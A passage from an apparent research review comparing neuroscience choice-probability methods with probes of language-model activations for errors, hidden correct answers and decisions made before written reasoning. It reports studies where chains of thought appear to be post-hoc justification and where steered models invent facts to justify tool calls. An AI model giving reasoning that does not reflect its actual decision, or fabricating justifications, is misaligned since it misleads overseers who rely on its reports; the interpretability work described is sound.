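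The researchers also tested the decoder for the required response on errors alone, where a decoder that detected only the moving hand would score below chance. Over the full 800 milliseconds of each trial, the average score was not significantly above chance. In three of the six people, the decoder scored above chance between 430 and 530 milliseconds after the digit appeared. This is weak evidence that the decoder follows the required response when people make mistakes.

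The evidence was stronger when they tested, for each hand separately, whether the decoder could distinguish trials where that hand was the correct one from trials where it was the wrong one. On average, it could do this for both hands. A general error signal would not explain that result, because it would have raised the score for one hand and lowered it for the other. The decoder might still have been reading the result of the comparison with 5 rather than an intention to press a button, since the two always went together.

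Charles and colleagues also found that the accuracy decoder gave a higher probability of error when the decoders for the two responses disagreed more strongly. Sun and colleagues' error detector for additions relies on the same comparison. The correlation in Charles and colleagues' data doesn't show that the brain itself compares the two responses. An error is by definition a mismatch between them, so any three good decoders would produce this correlation.

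### Errors in the mouse motor cortex

Chae, Sihn and Kim (2023) used errors to find out whether mice make wrong decisions because they misperceive the stimulus or because they fail to use what they perceived. They reanalysed recordings from the anterior lateral motor cortex, which helps plan movements. In one data set, 19 mice felt a pole touch a front or back whisker, waited 1.3 seconds and then licked left or right for water. In the other, six mice heard a high or low tone and waited two seconds. The mice were wrong on about 23% of the touch trials and 13% of the tone trials.

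The researchers found a direction in the neural activity that best separated the two stimuli while the stimulus was present, and another that best separated left from right licks during the wait. They made the two directions perpendicular to avoid capturing the same information twice. On error trials, activity along the sensory direction still indicated the true stimulus, though less distinctly than on correct trials, and activity along the choice direction moved towards the wrong side.

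The researchers included error trials, grouped by lick, when they fitted the choice direction, which could by itself explain this result. But a classifier they trained only on correct trials also predicted the incorrect licks the animals made on error trials. The same brain area can therefore carry one signal that follows the stimulus and another that follows the choice, and which one a decoder picks up may depend on when the researcher reads the activity.

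On error trials, the choice signal leaned towards the wrong side before the stimulus began, so Chae and colleagues attributed the errors to a bias that the sensory information failed to correct. They saw no early lean on correct trials, but a small one would be hard to detect. If the mice had no overall preference, their biases before the stimulus should average to zero. With 13% errors, an average bias of one unit towards the wrong side on error trials would be balanced by only 0.15 units towards the right side on correct trials. The study also combined neurons from different sessions as if it had recorded them together, so it describes errors on average rather than how any single error unfolded.

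### Choice signals that change with the stimulus

Researchers often report one choice probability per neuron, either by combining all stimuli or by using only ambiguous ones. Chicharro, Panzeri and Haefner (2021), in *Stimulus-dependent relationships between behavioral choice and sensory neural responses*, showed that a single value can be misleading. In their model, the brain combines evidence into a total and chooses "right" if the total exceeds a threshold. If the motion is clearly leftward, the animal chooses "right" only when the total is unusually high. The trials with the two choices therefore differ more in their evidence than they would for an ambiguous stimulus, and a neuron whose activity is correlated with the total has a choice probability further from 0.5. For weak correlations, the distance from 0.5 grows by this factor:

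h(p) = √(2π) × φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) / [4p(1 − p)]

Here p is the share of trials on which the animal makes a given choice, φ is the standard normal density, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The factor is 1 when the choices are evenly split and about 1.22 when they are split 90 to 10, so a choice probability of 0.55 would rise to about 0.56.

Such a small change is hard to measure in one neuron because the animal rarely makes one of the two choices, just as a probe is hard to test on a very accurate model because the model rarely makes errors. With 30 trials and a 90 to 10 split, the animal makes the rarer choice about three times, and the standard error of the choice probability is about 0.18. Chicharro and colleagues therefore combined 107 neurons from the data of Britten and colleagues. Among the 74 whose average choice probability was above 0.5, choice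 probability rose for clearer stimuli by more than the formula predicts. In a smaller group of neurons, it rose when the motion was in the preferred direction and fell when the motion was in the opposite direction. Chicharro and colleagues warn that comparisons between neurons or tasks may partly reflect which stimuli the researchers used.

### The decision or the movement

Monkeys in these experiments usually report their decision by looking at one of two targets, so activity that predicts the choice may reflect the planned eye movement. Laamerad and colleagues tested this in area MT, where each neuron responds to one part of the visual field, its receptive field. They trained two monkeys to look in the direction of the motion they saw. At 64 recording sites, the monkey looked towards the receptive field to choose the preferred direction, and the mean choice probability was 0.527. At 65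 other sites, it looked away from the receptive field to make that choice, and the mean was 0.488.

This difference arose through training. When the monkeys had learned to judge only moving stripes, the two groups of sites had almost equal choice probabilities, 0.513 and 0.512. After weeks of training on moving dots, the values measured with the same stripes were 0.55 and 0.487. When the researchers then silenced MT neurons with a drug, the monkeys tended to look away from the silenced neurons' receptive fields, whichever way the stimulus moved. The activity therefore influenced the monkeys' responses, but at least part of it concerned where to look rather than the stimulus's direction.

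Eye movements probably don't explain every choice signal. Laamerad and colleagues note that other experiments found choice signals without an eye movement, and that their own 67-millisecond stimuli were unusually brief. In *Functional links between sensory representations, choice activity, and sensorimotor associations* (2020), many neurons in a parietal area called CIP were tuned to the choice or the eye movement but not both. Choice and eye movement are harder to separate in *Sensory and Choice Responses in MT Distinct from Motion Encoding* (2023), where choice probabilities exceeded 0.7 after the stimulus disappeared, while the monkeys waited to move their eyes.

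Activity can also predict a choice without contributing to it. Hou, Laamerad and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*, silenced the neurons around their electrodes in two visual areas and measured the remaining electrical signals, which partly reflect input from elsewhere. For signals between 70 and 150 cycles per second, the mean choice probability fell from 0.521 to 0.501. For those between 30 and 70, it fell only from 0.526 to 0.521, even though the local neurons were no longer firing and so could not influence the decision.

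Neuroscientists still debate how useful choice probability is, partly because its values vary widely between similar studies. Pletenev, Born and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing Choice Probability*, compared 150 estimates from 59 studies of macaques and found that they were consistent across most tasks and brain areas after accounting for how sensitive the neurons were to the stimulus. But values were higher for images that viewers can see in two ways and lower in V1, the first visual area of the cortex.

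### What carries over to language models

The decoding methods carry over almost directly to language models. A researcher can group a model's responses by correct answer and given answer, weight the groups equally, and test the probe both on errors alone and with the given answer held fixed. The counterpart of an eye movement is the word the model writes. If a model always answers "yes" or "no", a probe may detect preparation to write a particular word rather than the decision behind it. Letting "A" stand for yes in half the prompts and for no in the other half would separate the two.

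Choice probability is harder to apply to language models because it relies on noise in the brain, which produces different activity and different choices for the same stimulus. A language model's activations at the end of a given prompt are the same on every run, so every comparison between trials would be a tie and the choice probability would be exactly 0.5.

A researcher could calculate a choice probability for each prompt after the model has written some reasoning. But the reasoning differs between samples, so the researcher would need to compare the result with a text-only baseline.

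With a language model, a researcher can repeat a run exactly, change a single activation vector and attribute any difference in the output to that change. Neuroscientists can't fully control an animal's state from one trial to the next, and Hou and colleagues found that signals between 5 and 30 cycles per second reflected the results of earlier trials as well as the coming choice. Errors are also much easier to collect from a model, which can answer thousands of extra questions, whereas Charles and colleagues had to exclude seven of their 13 volunteers for making too few mistakes.

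## Mistakes models make unprompted in arithmetic, recall and variable tracking

A researcher can collect hundreds of a language model's errors even on a task it almost always gets right. Sun and colleagues ran Gemma 2 2B on about 320,000 additions of two three-digit numbers with sums below 1,000, and it got 3,329 wrong, or 1.04%. On a random sample of these additions, a probe that read only the model's output would match the true answer about 99% of the time, so they tested their probes on a set of 800, half of which the model had gotten wrong.

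### Two digits from the same activations

The prompt contained two worked additions and then a new one. Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time, so the activations at the equals sign come just before the first digit of the answer, which is between 2 and 9 for these sums. The probes had to predict that digit. The set contained 100 sums for each first digit the model gave, so a probe for the model's output could not score well by guessing a common digit.

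Sun and colleagues tried four kinds of probe at each of the model's 26 layers. The linear probe computes one weighted sum of the activations and rounds it to the nearest whole number. The logistic probe computes a separate weighted sum for each digit and picks the digit with the highest. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a small neural network with 512 hidden units. The circular probe computes two weighted sums, treats them as the coordinates of a point on a plane and converts the point's angle into a digit:

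digit = (10 / 2π) × atan2(w₁ · x, w₂ · x)

Here x is the activation vector, w₁ and w₂ are the probe's two sets of weights, and atan2 gives the angle. The researchers chose this design because the sums formed clusters by first digit, arranged roughly in a circle, when they plotted activations from a late layer.

The linear probe did badly at every layer. The other three improved with depth and levelled off in the last four or five layers, at the scores of over 90% reported earlier for both the model's digit and the true one. On this balanced set, a probe that read only one of the two digits could not score much above 50% on the other, so both digits can be read from the same vector even when they differ. The researchers found the same pattern in Phi-3, a 3.8-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, and in Gemma on subtraction and on numbers of up to five digits.

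All but one of the 3,329 errors had a wrong first digit. The tens digit was also wrong in about 66% of them and the ones digit in about 16%. This is plausibly because the model has to write the first digit before the others, even though that digit depends on whether the rest of the sum carries.

These counts don't show how far the model's first digit was from the true one. If it was usually one too high, a probe trained on the true digit could read the model's digit and subtract one whenever the activations also contained some sign of an error. An MLP could learn this rule. A circular probe, which has only two weighted sums, is much less able to, but it did about as well, so this rule is probably not the main explanation.

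### Whether the probe does the addition

Sun and colleagues tested the objection that the probe for the true digit simply adds the two numbers itself. They trained MLP probes to read the digits of both numbers at layer 5, and accuracy ranged from 88% for the first number's tens digit to 100% for the second number's ones digit. A probe that could do the addition should therefore also predict the first digit of the sum at layer 5, but the probes predicted that digit accurately only in much later layers.

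This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, but it doesn't rule out others. The probes had only 560 training sums, which may be too few to learn addition from how layer 5 represents the numbers. A later layer might convert the numbers into a form that is easier to add. For example, if it represented the size of each number along a line, a probe could add them with just a weighted sum.

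Sun and colleagues think the probes are more likely to be refining partial, noisy information about the result, which the model's output step fails to decode fully, than reading a clean copy of the correct answer. For instance, the activations might support both 3 and 4 as the first digit, with the model writing 4 and a trained probe correctly picking 3. If so, the model did not first arrive at the right answer and then replace it with a wrong one.

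### Catching errors in sums and word problems

Sun and colleagues tested five error detectors. Three compared separate probes for the two digits, as described earlier. A fourth used a pair of circular probes trained together, and the fifth was a single MLP that predicted directly whether the model was right. Most exceeded 90% accuracy on the balanced set, and the best reached about 95%.

Even the best detector, though, would mostly raise false alarms at the model's natural error rate. If it were 95% accurate on both right and wrong answers, then out of 10,000 sums it would flag about 99 of the 104 errors and about 495 correct answers.

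The researchers then took addition-only word problems from GSM8K, the school mathematics set, and replaced the numbers with random three-digit ones. The model wrote each step of its working as an equation. Without further training, detectors trained on the plain sums were about 85% accurate on these steps, nearly as accurate as detectors trained on the steps themselves. The detectors trained on plain sums had therefore learned something more general than the format of the original prompts.

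When the model wrote its working freely, the best detector was 72% accurate. The best probe for the model's digit still reached 87%, but the best probe for the true digit reached only 69%. Half of these steps were errors, so that probe may have matched the true digit on as few as 38% of the errors. The evidence that a probe can read the correct answer is therefore much weaker for ordinary written reasoning than for bare sums.

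### Values the prompt has already given

Models also make mistakes when the answer is written in the prompt. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) studied prompts that set KEY1 to one word, such as "apple", and KEY2 to another, such as "banana", with filler text after each. The model then had to give the value of KEY1. The filler repeated the competing word 12 times to make the model more likely to answer with it. In a second task, the prompt gave one key several values in turn, and the model had to give the first. The answer was always one of about 50 words.

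Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, often named the wrong word. The researchers trained a linear probe to identify the right word from the final layer's activations just before the model answered. They then scored the probe on the trials the model got wrong. Each row below comes from 800 trials, and a random guess would be right about 2% of the time.

| Task | Filler (tokens) | Model's accuracy | Probe's accuracy when the model named a wrong word |
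|---|---|---|---|
| Two keys | 256 | 20.0% | 73.9% |
| Two keys | 512 | 0.0% | 39.0% |
| First of several values | 256 | 6.9% | 35.4% |
| First of several values | 512 | 0.0% | 12.4% |

The study's headline result, 73.9%, is the best of its four. In that condition, a probe at the middle layer scored only 8.3%, so the right word becomes readable late in the model's computation. Too little data may explain some of the lower scores, because 400 training trials provide only about eight examples of each word.

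The study's main text describes training the probe on the trials where the model named a wrong word, but its appendix describes training on half of all trials and testing on the errors in the other half. Training only on errors matters less here than with yes/no answers, because knowing that the model's word is wrong rules out only one of 50 possible words. At 512 tokens the model was wrong on every trial, so the two procedures are almost the same.

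A more serious problem is that the right word appears in the prompt. In the study's template, the question always asks for KEY1, so a probe could score well by detecting which word came first, even if the model hadn't chosen it as the answer. Asking for KEY1 on half the trials and KEY2 on the rest would test this, because the probe's output should change with the question only if it reads the answer.

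Karim and colleagues also estimate how much information about the right word the model uses and how much the probe finds. If there are M equally likely words and the error rate is ε, the information in a set of answers is at least:

log M − h(ε) − ε log(M − 1)

Here h(ε) is the entropy, in nats (units based on natural logarithms), of an event with probability ε. Identifying one of 50 words perfectly requires 3.91 nats. In the easiest condition, the model's best guess among the 50 words was right on 25.5% of all trials, which implies at least 0.45 nats. The same formula gives 2.32 nats for the probe. The study acknowledges that this comparison is rough, because the probe's figure comes from error trials alone and the right words may not be equally common there.

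### Recognising right answers the model does not give

Earlier studies of factual questions mostly used a different kind of probe, which takes the activations for a question together with a proposed answer and scores how likely the answer is to be correct. This is easier than finding the answer in activations from before the model has written anything, because the probe only has to distinguish correct proposed answers from incorrect ones.

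*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared such probes' answers with those that two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, rated most probable. The probes were more accurate on all three question sets, by margins ranging from less than one percentage point to more than 20. The paper sorted the disagreements by how confident the probe and the model each were, whereas some researchers had taken gaps like these as a sign that models "lie".

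The paper uses the term confabulation for cases where the model was confidently wrong and the probe was unsure, and heterogeneity for cases where the model and the probe did well on different questions. It reserves "deception", in quotation marks, for cases where the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong. It found a significant number of these in only one of the three question sets. Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration, meaning that their confidence better matched how often they were right.

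Averaging the model's and the probe's predictions was often more accurate than using either alone. On science questions, GPT-J was right 84.1% of the time, the probe 88.6% and the weighted average 90.5%. The probe therefore lacked some information that the model's output contained. The comparison also favoured the probes, because they had trained on the task and the models had not. After Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on the same kind of questions, its answers were more accurate than the probe's on two of the three question sets.

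Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, sampled 30 answers to each question and used a probe to pick the one most likely to be correct. On trivia questions that Mistral-7B-Instruct usually got wrong but sometimes got right, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points in some cases. Part of that gain comes from how the questions were selected. The model's usual answer to them is wrong by definition, so any method that sometimes picks another answer will improve on it. A fair measure of the probe is how much more accurate it is than a random choice from the same 30 answers, a comparison the study included.

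Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned the idea of hidden knowledge into a measurement. For each question, they collected right and wrong answers and defined knowledge as:

K = share of (right, wrong) pairs in which the right answer gets the higher score

An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, while an internal score uses its activations. A model has hidden knowledge when an internal score gives a clearly higher K than every external one. The researchers tested for this with about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers, sampling 1,000 answers to each. On average, a linear probe's K was 40% higher, in relative terms, than that of the best external score they tried. The gap was 57% for Gemma-2-9B and 14% for Llama-3-8B.

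One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76. It never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 samples, but the probe ranked that answer first. When asked whether each proposed answer was true, the model gave both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" a probability of 0.98. So the model's output also contained some of the information missing from its sampled answers, but only when the prompt supplied the right answer.

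Gekhman and colleagues' result is more convincing because of how they trained the probe. In most training pairs, the right answer was the model's first choice, and the wrong answer was one it produced less readily. The probe could therefore have learned to detect the model's first choice, but it would then have scored "BMW" above "Volvo Buses". Its success on cases like this one suggests that it detects something closer to correctness.

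The model never produced a right answer on 56% of questions. The probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one in only a minority of these cases, which made up 9% of all questions.

### Wrong answers without a trace of the right one

The right answer is also hard to detect when a model keeps making the same mistake. Orgad and colleagues trained probes to predict from a single answer what kind of question it came from. The AUC was 0.84 to 0.90 for questions on which the model gave many different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for those on which it gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. A model's activations may look similar for stable errors and other answers. Methods that choose among samples also can't help if every sample is wrong.

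Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, tested whether Qwen2.5-0.5B retained a correct answer internally after its final answer was wrong. The model had to combine a few numbers into an equation that reached a target, and it often wrote several attempts. In 490 cases, its first equation was right and its last was wrong. A correctness probe scored the first equations 0.856 on average and the last 0.154. That second score was not far above the 0.088 average for last equations when both were wrong. Yeung and Ramaswamy conclude that the model had not kept a hidden correct answer.

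That conclusion doesn't follow from the scores. The probe predicts whether the equation the model is about to write will be right, so a low score before a wrong equation is an accurate prediction. The activations could still contain the earlier correct equation, which remains in the text the model has written. Testing this would require a probe trained to identify the correct equation itself.

*Whack a mole with a broken hammer*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives better evidence of a missing answer. Qwen2.5-1.5B read about 4,000 simulated login sessions in which an account locks after three failed attempts, and a probe was used to identify the current state from the model's activations. The probe was right 88.6% of the time, compared with 76.9% for a text-only baseline. But when event counts alone did not determine the state, it was right on only 50.8% of choices between two failures and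 a locked account, where guessing would give 50%, and no layer gave meaningfully better accuracy.

When such a probe is wrong, the model may have miscounted, in which case the probe is reading the model's wrong count correctly, or the activations may contain no count, in which case the probe's output is a guess. The probe's accuracy doesn't distinguish these cases, and neither does its confidence, since this probe was 79% to 93% confident when it was wrong.

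A split-half test can help separate the model's mistakes from the probe's. The researcher trains two new probes on separate halves of the training data and compares their predictions on the cases where the original probe was wrong. If the activations clearly encode a wrong state, both new probes should predict it. For example, two probes that each read that state correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, would agree on at least 81% of cases. In *Whack a mole with a broken hammer*, the two new probes agreed on only 34%, which suggests that most of the errors came from the probe.

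High agreement would be harder to interpret, because two probes that rely on the same surface cue also agree. After a failed attempt and five to eight uneventful turns, the original probe classified the two-failure state correctly only 10% of the time and mostly labelled it locked. Two probes with that bias would often agree even if neither could read a count. The experiment also doesn't show how the model's own answers would have compared with the probe's, because the model only read the sessions and never had to act on them. In a test on a model's wrong answers, the split-half check would be most useful where the probe matches neither the model's answer nor the correct one.

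### Whether the model uses the correct answer

Sun and colleagues asked Gemma to redo the steps in the word problems that their detector had flagged. Of the 178 that were really wrong, Gemma corrected at most 21 (11.8%). This is some indirect evidence on whether the model uses a correct answer that can be read from its activations. If the activations did contain the right answer for most of these steps, Gemma rarely gave it on a second attempt.

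Changing the activations is a more direct test. Yeung and Ramaswamy's correctness probe ranked right and wrong attempts almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.98, but adding its direction to the activations of Qwen2.5-0.5B just before the model answered did not make it more accurate. Depending on the strength of the addition, accuracy was between 7 points lower and 2 points higher than with a random direction, which was within the noise for 97 test cases.

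In the September 2026 experiment described earlier, Tiwari and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to split a truth probe's signal into features. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a dictionary, which here contained 16,384. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe's direction and, separately, by how sensitive Gemma-2-9B's output was to each. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

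Removing the whole direction changed 18.1% of the model's true/false answers. Removing just 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 12.1%, while removing 16 random ones changed less than 1%. But in a test on 800 statements, accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%, as 86 answers switched from "True" to "False" and only four switched the other way. The removed features seem to push the model towards "True", and removing them made it answer "False" more often, whether or not that was correct.

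The model was told to answer incorrectly in this experiment, so the results provide little evidence about ordinary mistakes. For Gemma's additions, the comparable test would be to delete the signal the true-digit probe reads when the model gets a sum wrong. If the output stayed the same, that signal probably had little influence on the error. Deleting it on sums the model gets right would show whether the model normally relies on it.

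Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, showed that a model can sometimes use information from its own failed reasoning. They had two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, reason in writing and saved the activations at each token. They then told the models to answer the same question directly, and replaced the activations at the end of the prompt with each saved vector in turn. Some replacements led to the correct answer even when the written reasoning had ended in a wrong one.

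For each question, they averaged the vectors that had worked, subtracted half the average of those that hadn't, and turned the direct prompt's activations to point in the resulting direction. This produced the right answer on 64% of the questions that one model had got wrong both with and without written reasoning, and on 70% of such questions for the other model. But the method needs the correct answer to choose among around 200 vectors, some of which could easily produce the right answer to a yes/no question by chance.

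Chance is a much less likely explanation on GSM8K, where the answer is a number. Llama 3.1 8B got 9% of answers right with the direct prompt alone and 85% with full written reasoning. With altered activations, it was about as accurate as with full written reasoning, but it also wrote an average of 39 tokens, often short calculations, before finishing. The altered activations may have led the model to work out the answer rather than state one it had already computed.

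## Answers and actions predicted before any written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before giving a final answer. If a probe can predict that answer from the activations just before the reasoning begins, the model's answer may already be fixed, and the reasoning may only justify it. But the probe might instead be reading the correct answer or a cue in the prompt.

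### Yes/no answers

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for early answers in five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, using four yes/no tasks. In Anachronisms, the model judged whether a sentence contained something out of its time, such as an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima. In Logical Deduction, it judged statements about the order of a few objects. In the other two, it judged whether an action was socially acceptable and whether a sentence about sport was plausible. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers read the activations at the colon.

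They used a difference-of-means probe. For each layer, they averaged the activations over the training questions the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted:

w = mean activation for "yes" − mean activation for "no"

The score for a new question is the cosine similarity between its activations and w, which measures how closely their directions match. The model had to pick option A or B, and the researchers randomised which one meant yes, so w reflects the meaning of the answer rather than its letter. They trained each probe on 500 questions and tested it on another 500. The table gives each model's accuracy with written reasoning and the AUC of its best probe.

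| Model | Anachronisms | Logical Deduction | Social acceptability | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 77.2% / 0.997 | 62.2% / 0.688 | 81.2% / 0.996 | 76.4% / 0.924 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.8% / 0.999 | 89.6% / 0.878 | 88.6% / 0.996 | 89.0% / 0.956 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.2% / 0.988 | 67.6% / 0.707 | 85.4% / 0.993 | 74.2% / 0.808 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 78.8% / 0.996 | 83.2% / 0.690 | 86.6% / 0.998 | 81.0% / 0.903 |
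| Qwen 2.5 7B | 87.0% / 1.000 | 88.6% / 0.778 | 86.4% / 0.998 | 87.0% / 0.961 |

Cox and colleagues conclude that the models usually settle on an answer before reasoning, except on Logical Deduction. Reasoning helped most on that task, raising Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6%. The researchers appear to have chosen the layer that scored best on the test questions, which probably inflates the AUCs slightly.

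### Comparing the scores with the truth reader's ceiling

Gemma 2 2B answers 77.2% of the Anachronisms questions correctly. If its answers and errors are evenly split between yes and no, a probe that reads only the correct answer could score at most 0.772, far below the 0.997 that the actual probe scored.

Cox and colleagues don't report how the answers split, but a looser limit applies whatever the split. The ceiling is the average of two shares, the share of the model's "yes" answers that are correct and the share of its "no" answers that are correct. The higher share can't exceed 1, and the lower one can't exceed the overall accuracy, a. Therefore:

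ceiling ≤ (1 + a) / 2

For Gemma 2 2B on Anachronisms, the limit is 0.886. The probes exceed their limits in all ten results for Anachronisms and social acceptability and in three of the five for sports. None of the Logical Deduction probes exceeds its limit, and three of them score below the model's accuracy, so they could be reading either answer with some error.

A truth reader can still exceed the ceiling if its scores are less extreme on hard questions. It then misorders only pairs where the model is wrong about both questions. For Gemma 2 2B, with evenly split answers and errors, it could reach 1 − 0.228², or about 0.948, which is still below 0.997. But it could score close to 1 if nearly all the errors were of one kind, such as answering "yes" when there is no anachronism. The model's threshold for answering "yes" would then be lower than a correct judge's, and the AUC doesn't depend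 on that threshold.

The argument also depends on what the test labels were. Cox and colleagues describe them as the model's final answers, but call them only "labels" in their formula for the AUC. If they were the correct answers, an AUC of 0.997 would mean that the probe tracks the correct answer even when the model is wrong. Scoring the probe on just the questions the model got wrong would resolve both problems. The model's accuracy was 77.2%, so about 114 of its 500 test answers should be wrong. That is enough for a useful test, but Cox and colleagues don't report one.

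Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but the model recommended walking in 85% to 100% of samples under each of five system prompts. Jo read the model's activations with an activation oracle, a pretrained tool that answers questions about activations and needs no training on the task. Before the model had written its answer, the oracle answered "walk" 68% of the time, more often than it did for neutral text. Its usual answer on unrelated text was "drive". This is evidence that the oracle was reading the model's own answer, since a tool that read the correct one would have answered "drive". But all 210 samples concern the same question, and the oracle might be detecting whatever makes walking seem sensible rather than the model's decision to recommend it.

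### Concepts, cues and option letters

Cox and colleagues doubt that the models have a feature meaning "my answer is A". They think the probes more likely detect concepts such as "implausible", which determine the answer once the model applies them to a sentence. To check, they multiplied w by the matrix that turns final activations into token scores and looked at the highest-scoring tokens. For Gemma 2 9B on Anachronisms, these included "impossible". For the "no" direction in Qwen 2.5 1.5B's judgements of social acceptability, they included "unacceptable" and "inappropriate". Many of the other tokens were meaningless fragments.

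If a model wrongly judges a sentence implausible and answers accordingly, a probe that reads that judgement is output-following in a useful sense, because it could be used to warn of the mistake. A probe that reads only the cue behind the judgement, such as a mention of a smartphone, is less useful. Cox and colleagues do not report a text-only baseline, which would show how well such words predict the model's answers.

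Randomising the option letters, as they did, separates an option's content from its letter. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, show why this matters. They trained probes on four-option science questions for two models that answered without written reasoning, then reassigned the letters without retraining the probes. Right after the last option, the probes could identify the position of the winning option but not its new letter. Just before the model answered, they could identify the letter but not the position. Wong and colleagues sometimes describe the winning option as the correct one and sometimes as the one the model chooses, and changing the letters can't separate the two.

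They also took the part of the activations that the probes used and copied it from one run of the model to another. Copying it at the position right after the last option had almost no effect on the output, while copying it at the final token before the answer had a strong effect. The probes could therefore read the early signal, but that signal did not by itself determine the answer.

### Whether the reasoning changes the answer

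Cox and colleagues sampled the models' responses with some randomness, but the activations at the colon are always the same for a given prompt. A near-perfect AUC therefore means that the model's answer is almost entirely predictable from the prompt, even if the probe reads only a cue. But the model may not have chosen its answer by that point, just as a person who gets the same result every time they do a long sum may still need to work it out on paper.

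To test whether the models needed their reasoning, the researchers took 50 correct responses for each combination of model and task and replaced the reasoning with dots. In 18 of the 20 combinations, at most 20% of the answers changed. The two exceptions were on the sports task, where 52% of answers changed for Gemma 2 9B and 32% for Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Reasoning could still change answers that didn't require it. When the researchers substituted reasoning that implied the opposite answer, 52% to 78% of the Anachronisms answers changed.

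The test with dots doesn't show that the model had already worked out its answer at the colon. On Logical Deduction, Qwen 2.5 3B never changed its answer when dots replaced the reasoning, yet the probe's AUC was only 0.690. The model may have worked out the answer only when giving it, or the activations at the colon may have encoded it in a form this simple probe can't read. So a low AUC isn't good evidence that the model needed its reasoning either. The 50 responses were also all correct, so they don't show whether the models settle on wrong answers in advance.

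### Steering the answer

Cox and colleagues then took questions the model had answered correctly and added multiples of w to the activations at every token after the prompt, to push the model towards the other answer. For every model and task, this flipped more answers than adding random vectors of the same length orthogonal to w. The random vectors often flipped about half the answers, as one would expect if they disrupted the model so much that it was guessing. They flipped fewer answers in larger models, which made the effect of w clearer.

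GPT-5-mini classified the reasoning behind the flipped answers. Sometimes the steered model supported its new answer with a false premise, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases the reasoning was accurate but the answer contradicted it, which Cox and colleagues take as evidence that steering can change the answer without acting through the written reasoning. But in a random sample of 200 classified responses, 108 contained both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow from them, so many of the flips may come from damaged reasoning.

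Cox and colleagues note that they were still adding w when the model wrote its answer, so w may have pushed the model directly towards certain answer tokens rather than changing an earlier decision. Stopping the addition at the end of the reasoning would test this. They also steered only questions that the model had got right. Its original answer to each of these was the correct one, so steering pushed it away from both at once, and the flips don't show which of the two w represents.

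The direction can also predict an answer while having little influence on it. For GPT-OSS-20B, a model trained to reason at length, the AUC on Anachronisms exceeded 0.9, but adding w was hardly more effective than adding random vectors. On the other three tasks, the AUC was considerably lower than for the other models. Cox and colleagues suggest that such models do more of the computation that determines the answer during their written reasoning.

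### Tool calls

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found stronger signs of early decisions in two other models trained to reason, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. The models had to decide whether to call a tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one. The researchers trained linear probes to predict the models' actual choices on two benchmarks. Before a model had written any reasoning, the probes predicted its choices with an AUC above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.9 in the fourth.

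The AUC dropped when the reasoning was about 5% complete, then rose to almost 1 by the end. The probe's predictions before the reasoning matched those at the end just over 80% of the time. In the remaining cases, the reasoning may have changed the decision, or the first probe may have been wrong.

Both benchmarks supply a correct action for every prompt. In When2Call, about 57% of prompts require a tool, and the rest require a direct answer, a request for missing information or an admission that the tools can't help. Esakkiraja and colleagues report how well the probe predicts the model's action, but they don't give separate results for prompts where that action was wrong. They also don't report a text-only baseline.

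This gap matters because some prompts contain simple clues to the correct action. Some When2Call prompts offer no tools. The other benchmark combines two existing sets, one where no available tool fits the request and one of straightforward tool calls. A probe that detected which set a prompt came from could identify the correct action every time, and would predict the model's action well if the model was usually right.

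Suppose a model wrongly calls a tool on 150 of the roughly 1,570 When2Call prompts that don't require one. If the probe predicts a call on most of the 150, it follows the model's action and can't be reading only whether a tool fits the request. If it predicts no call on most of them, its high AUC came mainly from cases where the model was right. The researchers could also calculate the AUC within the 1,570 prompts alone. This would hold the correct action fixed, much as neuroscientists hold the stimulus fixed to calculate choice probability. A high AUC could still come from misleading cues, such as a tool whose name resembles the request. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) trains separate probes for whether a tool is needed and whether the model calls one.

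Steering also changed the models' actions. Esakkiraja and colleagues subtracted the mean activations for "no tool" from those for "tool" and added or subtracted multiples of the difference. At the strongest setting, this flipped between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, benchmark and direction. A vector of similar size from an unrelated true/false task flipped none. This is a better control than a random vector, because it shows that steering with another meaningful vector isn't enough to flip decisions.

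In one example, a user asked the model to play "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't play the song, but with steering it set the volume to 100. Two other language models compared the responses with and without steering and categorized them. Among the Qwen3-4B responses on When2Call that had flipped to a tool call, the two models chose the same category for 58. In 53 of these, they found that Qwen3-4B had invented facts or intentions to justify the call.

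These results are good evidence that this direction influences tool calls, but the direction could represent either a decision to call a tool or a judgement that a tool fits the request.

### Decisions that form during the reasoning

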